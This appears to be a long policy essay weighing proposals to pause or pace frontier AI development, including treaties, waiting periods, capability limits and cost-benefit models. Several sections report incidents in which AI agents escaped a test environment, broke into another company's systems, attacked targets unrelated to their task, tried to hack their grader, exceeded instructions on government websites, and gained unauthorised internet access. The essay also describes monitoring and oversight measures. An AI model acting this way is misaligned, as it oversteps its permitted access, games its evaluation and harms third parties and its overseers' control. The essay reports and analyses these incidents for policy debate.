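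That complaint is hard to answer. If staff used the promise to reassure people who worried about Anthropic's role in the race, the company benefited from it for more than two years and withdrew it before keeping it required much sacrifice. The old policy did produce some safeguards. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. But the policy gives little reason to think a company will hold itself to a pause that requires sacrifice.

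### A treaty that takes the decision away from companies

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty so that governments would decide when a model is too dangerous. The treaty would cover models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, which AI safety institutes would set and revise as methods improve. Scholefield and colleagues had good reason to leave the number open, since the earlier proposals they reviewed start regulating at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

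The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development. They could examine its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The unacceptable risk that triggers a pause could come from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. Once the institutes found such a risk, member states would have to make sure that development of that model stopped. Work on other models could continue, even at the same company. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It would make no exception for an international research laboratory, whereas several rival proposals would let such a laboratory build models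 that companies may not. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty could work only if the United States and China both joined.

The proposal is unclear about what happens when the institutes are unsure. They "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but a pause is required only if they determine that it does. Many models would meet neither condition, because tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe. If doubt is enough to stop a model, the treaty comes close to prohibiting models above the compute threshold by default. If the institutes must instead show that a model is dangerous, developers may continue despite the kind of ambiguity that Anthropic described.

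National loyalties are another problem. The most revealing tests require secret information about a model, and an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Other members would then have to accept its results. The Chinese government would in effect rely on an American institute to judge American companies, and vice versa, while both governments wanted their own companies to win. The treaty also sets no separate condition for ending a pause, so presumably a pause would last until the institutes changed their minds.

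Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may support such a treaty only after AI has done visible harm. In the meantime, they want companies to report incidents to warn the public and build support for stricter rules. In 2026, incidents at OpenAI also led the company to stop some of its own work.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. In early August, OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

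OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and went on testing the model, Li (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*. The company also delayed Astra's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

*Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI had halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, to improve the model's reasoning. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

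Accounts of the halt differ on its cause and date. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) dated it to July and linked it to the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Deutscher described the two-week stop as a response to the finding about Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited both developments as evidence of growing risk, so its slowdown probably had both causes.

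During the slowdown, OpenAI narrowed access to its systems, strengthened the barriers between its riskiest work and the internet, and expanded automatic monitoring of its models. The company aimed to alert staff to suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes. Staff then had another 30 minutes to stop the activity if they could not rule out malice. The monitoring required a substantial and continuing supply of computing power, equal to about 20% of what the monitored models needed.

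On 1 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced its concerns, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release was coming soon, but that only a limited group of testers could use the model's full abilities.

Of the two pauses, this one comes closer to a working if-then commitment. OpenAI had written down a threshold, and it acted on preliminary evidence without waiting for proof. Its later move to a restricted release also fits its original framework, in which safeguards could lower a model's score. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided when work could continue. The early warning also came from a real attack, which is awkward for the idea of stopping at warning signs. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems before its tests raised concerns about Astra.

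### OpenAI's September pause

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one case agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The incidents did not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

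Hours later the company paused training of its latest models. Condon's report at the time linked the decision to the growing number of reports about misbehaving agents. A month later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed it more specifically to one of OpenAI's research models gaining limited access to the internet in September. If the public learns what set off a pause only when it ends, outsiders cannot judge during the pause whether the response fits the danger.

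KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* lists reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models among the activities that restarted, so the halt appears to have covered both. OpenAI kept its wider business running and held its annual developer conference on 29 September.

OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 23 October, four weeks after the pause began, it announced that it had resumed. By then it had tightened security and barred internet access while training frontier models. An outside inspector could check whether a training system has internet access, but could not check OpenAI's confidence, which was the stated condition for resuming.

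The September incident also casts doubt on the decision to resume after the summer pause. OpenAI had strengthened the barriers between its riskiest work and the internet in August, yet a research model got online the following month. The model may have been running outside the systems OpenAI had secured. Even so, the company had judged its safeguards good enough to continue, and within weeks it had to stop again.

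The length of the pauses did not simply follow the severity of the incidents. In September, Sam Altman still called the attack on Hugging Face "the most severe event we've seen", but the later pause lasted about twice as long as the two-week halt in August. OpenAI may have become more cautious as incidents accumulated, or the repairs may have taken longer. Outsiders cannot tell which, because there is no published rule linking incidents to responses.

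OpenAI interrupted its most valuable work twice in three months, though no law had set the terms. Sceptics who thought a leading company would never do this were wrong. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. For now that decision rests with the company, since President Trump told reporters around the time of the September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

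## The case for slowing development without stopping it

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without a full stop. Its advocates expect AI to take over much of AI research soon and want to give safety work and government oversight time to keep up. Several of them run the companies that would have to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the temporary slowdowns of summer 2026 a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

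### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its website later showed 1,171. The signatories wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

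The letter is a request for what Carlsmith calls building the brakes. Nobody who signed it promised to slow down, which may help explain why some signatories were so senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Others wanted more than the letter requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

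Sam Altman had also become more open to slowing development since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He said on a podcast that OpenAI might have to pace development to give society time to strengthen its defences, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Why Amodei wants extra time now

In September, Amodei argued for slowing AI development because progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. He said the main cause was that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that METR later found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

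His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was equally misaligned and more capable could take over the entire internet by hijacking its computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

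Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or cheating. Studying them to learn about those dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

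This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it doesn't cover institutions. Amodei's plan consists largely of inspectors, common standards and diplomacy. Governments could have begun work on all of these in 2023 without a dangerous model to study. That year's open letter called for shared safety protocols and outside auditors.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

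1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

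Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the plan. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slower race can suit the company in front, but that doesn't explain why Altman, whose company was behind by Karpf's account, also liked the plan.

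### Why he still rejects a pause

Amodei's proposal would let training continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he added, "we would stop".

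That last remark itself describes a conditional pause, triggered by a change of mind at Anthropic, but Amodei did not describe the evidence that would bring this about. Much of his argument also depends on his belief that careful training, testing and a willingness to hold models back can make the risks "very small", since a pause would only postpone the benefits, and beating an authoritarian state to AI is worth little if nobody can control the result. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he doubts that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence.

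The essay outlines a law with five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, run mandatory tests.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents models from building their own successors without human involvement.
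5. The law paces the frontier as a whole. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the regulations.

### How the waiting period would work

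The fourth principle, a waiting period, is the most specific. Amodei proposes it to draw a line between the way companies have used AI in their own research for years, for instance to write code that filters data, and recursive self-improvement that no human takes part in or understands. He thinks that AI may be capable of such self-improvement soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

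After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. During that period, the developer could continue its research with older models and use the new model for other purposes, such as safety research. The restriction would lapse at the end of the period unless a qualified government agency had extended it.

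If AI became good enough to build its successor in a week, models could go through about fifty generations in a year. A 60-day wait would stretch each generation to at least 67 days, allowing only five or six a year. People would have two months to examine each model before it began work on the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison of the wait to "a control rod", which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

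The rule has two weak points. A developer might make a series of small improvements, none "significantly" greater than the last, and never trigger the 60-day wait. The wait also ends after a fixed time, like the pause proposed in the open letter of 2023, so unless the agency steps in, the developer may go ahead even if its researchers have learned nothing about the model.

### What Anthropic did itself

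Anthropic adopted a shorter pause as an experiment. Whenever it trains a model more capable than any before, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making its successors more capable. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time. He recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, and The Straits Times interpreted the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies.

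The mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei stressed that the decision was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay, and found and fixed more than 18,000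 security issues in its internal systems. If it is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

The delay is surprising. In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because stopping alone seemed pointless, yet it then held back its most important project alone, though its published rules probably did not require it to. It can also end the delay whenever it likes, since nobody outside the company has a say in whether its progress is satisfactory.

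### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Its model simulates how quickly AI speeds up AI research. Gould and Bostock separately ran the same model to estimate how long superintelligence would be delayed.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
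|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He calls this generous, and it is, since Amodei's wording covers only significant advances. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force for as long as AI research is speeding up, although Anthropic has announced only an experiment. Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes, and he says they are highly uncertain. The two analyses don't confirm each other, because any mistake in the model would affect both.

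The delays are short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose a new model would let them work 50% faster. If they have to wait 60 days for it, they still do work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so the wait sets them back by 20 days. These setbacks add up over several generations of models, and each is larger if the new model is a bigger improvement.

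Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but a 60-day wait would add about four months even under favourable assumptions. He could reply that the wait, like a control rod, is meant to prevent a runaway reaction, that an agency could lengthen it, and that his other principles would slow progress further. These points are fair, but he has given no numbers for the rest of the plan. As it stands, the waiting period is a sensible safeguard against the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement, but it would do little to slow development overall. Lifland likes the idea, recommends a longer wait, and thinks even 14 days would be useful practice.

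The training delay does even less by this measure. In Lifland's modelling, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers discovered in that time. But postponing capabilities was only one aim of the delay. Fixing 18,000 security issues could make Anthropic safer even if its next model arrived on the original date.

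### OpenAI's rising limits

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, however fast it is developed. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and they think every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same.

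Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes Altman and Brockman's two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each new threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

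A passage quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, gives an unusual reason for having limits, which is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". An AI that perfectly shared people's goals would leave them in charge if they wanted that, but they could hardly verify that it was perfectly aligned if they didn't understand it, and they would be relying on its goodwill from then on.

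Amodei's waiting period alone would let a developer eventually build a model of any power, as long as it waited between generations. Under OpenAI's limits alone, a developer could move as fast as it liked up to a threshold, but would then have to stop until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. Like the Statement on Superintelligence, OpenAI's proposal therefore has a "not until" form and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Unlike the Statement, it applies threshold by threshold and requires neither broad scientific consensus nor strong public buy-in, although OpenAI does say that society must decide how far AI should exceed people.

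OpenAI wants the rules to apply to all laboratories so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. It says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too dismissive of the principle, because a limit that rises only when developers prove their safeguards work could hold them back for years. But he is right about the effect for now, since no laboratory has to change anything until somebody sets the first limit.

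### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project supports much of Amodei's plan, including risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but disagrees with him about what the United States should do first. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the Americans are serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence. They would go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down too.

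The dispute is largely about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei hopes to reduce the risk greatly with an extra year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI helps with the safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the United States can't get the time it needs by slowing down on its own. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though he acknowledges that Amodei never quite says so. Coordination with authoritarian governments was one of the three steps in Amodei's September essay, but the November essay says little about it.

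Amodei would block models that become too capable for their safeguards, while the AI Futures Project would rather cap the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Its paper *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration of AI progress by a year. Larsen and Dean expect even that delay to be too short, and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

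No one knows how many years alignment will take. If Amodei is right about the timescale, pausing first is riskier than it looks, because the pause uses up the lead that American companies would need afterwards. Suppose the lead is nine months and treaty talks fail six months into the pause. The companies would have three months left to be careful, whereas Amodei's plan would let them spread all nine over the most dangerous stretch of development. If Lifland is right, nine months would not be enough however the companies used them, so trying for a treaty is worth using up most of the lead.

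However, each day of a pause might shorten the American lead by less than a day. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American models and may steal American algorithms, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy or steal.

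## The case against pausing

Two of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause are that a rival state might get ahead and that the benefits of AI would come later. People who worry much less about AI give the same reasons. Other opponents expect a pause to end in a sudden jump in capability, to entrench governments or leading companies, or to give a veto to whoever claims to speak for humanity. Each objection is much stronger against some kinds of pause than against others.

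### A rival state would take the lead

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of slowing down. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower progress, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted a need for some regulation but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day later he called the fears "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

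Trump held to this position through the autumn. Before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, later that month, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Condon reported that Trump agreed at the meeting to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

On 19 November Trump told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that AI was almost entirely good but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he ruled out. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed any "robust regulation", which would include strong American rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", which might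 not include them. In both versions he also rejected anything that would "control and stifle" AI, which would surely include a pause.

A serious argument against pausing is that a pause binds only the states that obey it. If advanced AI brings decisive military and economic power, a country that stops development for a year could hand that power to one that continues, which might be less careful and less free.

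This is a good argument against pausing unilaterally, but a much weaker one against a pause that begins only when rivals stop too. Nobody has established that China would refuse such a pause. At the same summit, Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Such statements are easy to make and don't show that China would admit inspectors, but they are a reason to ask China whether it would join a pause.

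Trump's account of the race is also compatible with a short pause. He said in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot", and a large lead would survive a few months' delay. His administration is also trying to hold China back. Days before the summit, it issued a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries. Trump has said that winning would help to address the risks, but he has not explained how.

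### The benefits would come later

Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals, now stresses what people would lose by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and even reverse ageing, so on this view pausing is also dangerous.

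A simple calculation shows how much a pause must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile in lives saved. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose AI would prevent a share *s* of those deaths. A year's delay then means 60 million × *s* more deaths. It also saves, on average, 8 billion × *d* lives, where *d* is how much the delay reduces the chance that AI kills everyone. The delay saves lives on balance only if *d* is more than 0.75% × *s*.

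| Share of deaths AI would prevent (*s*) | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay | As a fraction of a 2% risk | As a fraction of a 20% risk | As a fraction of a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 percentage points | 38% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.375 points | 19% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.075 points | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Even if AI would abolish death, someone who shares Hinton's upper estimate of 20% therefore needs to believe only that a year of safety work would remove about a twenty-fifth of the risk to favour a one-year pause. At a 2% risk, the year would have to remove more than a third of it, which is a lot to expect. The true thresholds are slightly lower, because AI prevents no deaths in the cases where it kills everyone.

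If a pause postpones every cure by a year, the total loss depends on *s*, the share of deaths AI would eventually prevent, however slowly the cures arrive. The years of trials that new medicines need therefore don't imply that *s* is small. Medical progress that continues during the pause does reduce *s*, and this includes work with the narrow AI systems that many pause proposals would allow.

The sum leaves out future generations, who would never exist after an extinction, and counting them greatly strengthens the case for delay. It also leaves out benefits that count against delay. Good AI might improve the quality of life for billions of people who were in no danger of dying that year, and a more capable AI might prevent pandemics and wars. The sum also counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 9, which makes sense only if AI would restore the 90-year-old's youth.

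Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone of PauseAI's American branch reject the idea that a pause means lost progress. They argue that people want safer aircraft more than they want new models sooner, and that researchers could use a pause to learn how to build AI well. This is persuasive about the direction of progress, but safer AI later doesn't help a patient who dies during the pause. A better reply is that, at the levels of risk that worried experts give, the benefits of even a modestly useful one-year pause outweigh the harm from delay.

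### Bostrom's model of when to wait

Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person would have about 1,400 years left. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

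He then lets safety improve with time. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the answer is about eight months. With a 50% risk it is more than nine years. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the model recommends launching at once in both cases, because waiting achieves too little.

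The eight-month figure depends on a questionable simplification. To give people an average of 40 more years to live, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. The actual rate is 0.75%, because most people are not yet old. With that rate, the same formula gives about eleven years instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, since people would age during the wait, but far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies.

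Bostrom's more elaborate model is less sensitive to this. It separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between that point and wide deployment. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the real system, and assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows again. If AGI is five years away and today's risk is 20%, the best pause in one version of the model is about nine months. At a 50% risk it is sixteen months. In some versions it is best to hurry towards AGI to reach the period of faster safety research sooner. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then take more time before deploying it widely.

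He chose these rates for illustration, though the idea behind them resembles Amodei's argument that researchers learn more from capable models. The larger weakness is the model's assumption that all the danger from AI comes at launch. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a system can do harm while people study it, even if its release is held back. A late pause also has to begin when the developer has the most to gain from breaking it.

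In another version of the model, developers don't know how risky the system is and run tests to find out. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that a fixed delay can't adjust to test results in this way. His work is therefore a better argument against a long or early pause than against a conditional one.

The most serious criticism is that Bostrom leaves out future people and most of what living people want apart from their own long and happy lives. Häggström makes this objection in *Full speed ahead!*, and thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance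 of immortality. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse this moral view as the whole truth, and that it is worth studying as part of a larger one. That is fair, but it means that his recommended waiting times are not advice on what humanity should do.

### Barnett's challenge to the moral case for delay

Advocates of delay often appeal to the future generations that Bostrom sets aside. Extinction would destroy everything those generations might have enjoyed, so even a tiny reduction in risk seems to outweigh years of lost cures. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues in *The standard case for delaying AI* that this reasoning rests on the contested assumption that a future run by AIs would be almost worthless. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone and left nothing behind, AIs that replaced people might have preferences and experiences of their own and carry on a civilisation of great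 value.

Barnett argues that a utilitarian who gives no species special weight cannot simply assume that human extinction would end all value, though he does not think extinction would be acceptable. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a different reason to hesitate over a pause, since some of them would die because of the delay. In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he compared three moral views and concluded that only one, which values the human species for its own sake, clearly favours a significant delay, and he finds that view the least compelling of the three.

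He also gave critics a worked example. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, and that without the pause AI would prevent all 68 million deaths a year. The pause would then lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, in exchange for lowering the risk by one percentage point. The arithmetic is right, but the example assumes that AI would prevent every death. If AI prevented less than about an eighth of them, the same pause would save lives on balance. It would also do so if it cut the risk from 20% to 10%. One critic accepted the arithmetic but expected a pause to cut the risk by well over one percentage point a year.

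The case for delay therefore needs something like Barnett's contested assumption only if the risk is low. In that case, a reply in the same discussion matters more. It argues that Barnett offers little evidence for the very strong claim that an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one. Nobody knows whether AIs will have experiences. Barnett responds that this ignorance supports acceleration as much as delay. This seems wrong, because a society that waits can still build its successors later, but it cannot reverse its own extinction.

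### A sudden jump when the pause ends

A pause on training might leave chipmakers and theorists free to keep working. Bostrom warns that the resulting stock of unused hardware and ideas, often called an overhang, could make progress explosive once the pause ended. If better chips and algorithms let developers get four times as much from the same budget each year, the first training run after a three-year pause could be 64 times as powerful as the last one before it. Without the pause, society would have met the same increase in three smaller steps and learned from each. In the extreme case, chips improve so much that anyone could train a dangerous model at home, and no government could keep control.

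Regulators could lift the pause in stages. If they raised the limit fourfold every six months, they would spread the 64-fold increase over eighteen months and could stop again if something went wrong. But they would have to keep enforcing the rules after the pause ended, when political support might be fading. A shorter pause also helps, because under the same assumptions a one-year pause leaves a fourfold jump.

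The size of the overhang depends on whether companies keep investing in a technology they may not be allowed to use. Wolajacy opposed a pause, arguing that investors would leave and progress would collapse. If so, chips and algorithms would improve more slowly, and the jump in capabilities after the pause would be smaller. Critics cite both a collapse in progress and a sudden jump as reasons not to pause, but each makes the other less likely.

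### More power for governments and leading companies

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. According to Garekar, he told companies that were frightened of their own models to slow down on their own and stop pretending they needed permission. He also said the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because they face huge liability claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

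A company's self-interest is a good reason to check its claims, but the danger may still be real. The charge of self-interest also doesn't fit every rule. Expensive tests for models of all sizes would favour big companies, which can spread the expense over many customers, but a ban on training beyond today's frontier would stop the leaders from pulling away while letting smaller companies catch up. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's, saying that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and the same rule is unlikely to both help the leaders and ruin them.

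Ball and Thompson feared the global authority that a worldwide ban might need. Bostrom adds that a moratorium in a single country could also be dangerous if it exempted national security, because AI work would move into military programmes, with less public oversight and a higher risk that someone would use AI to seize power.

Some of this power already exists at the national level. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The government relied on export control law because the country had no AI safety law. A law with a published trigger, a release condition and a right of appeal could authorise a halt while also limiting the government's discretion to impose one.

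That reply doesn't work for a worldwide prohibition, which would need powers that no international body now has. The danger grows with the length and scope of the pause. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and perhaps let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. He prefers a voluntary pause by the leading company, because it requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause has the same weakness as Anthropic's promise to hold back only while it leads.

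### A veto for whoever claims to speak for humanity

Barnett points out that "our values" could mean the values of one person, of everyone now alive, or of humanity across time, and that these often conflict. If so, a rule that forbids superintelligence until it serves shared values gives great power to whoever interprets them. Under a default prohibition, a government, a church or a campaign group could keep the technology from everyone just by announcing that humanity had not agreed.

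The conditions that Elmore and De Simone suggest show how this could happen. Besides solving alignment, they list seven things that might have to come first, including trustworthy institutions, plans for job losses, broad consensus (perhaps through a global referendum) and a cultural shift towards caring about future generations. If each of the seven independently had an 80% chance of being met by some date, the chance of all seven being met by then would be only 21%. Some would also be hard to verify. A referendum produces a vote count, but no one could say with authority that a culture had shifted enough.

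Häggström concedes that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a blanket prohibition, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Under that rule, no government or movement could block the decision by itself, and none could claim to know what people want without asking them.

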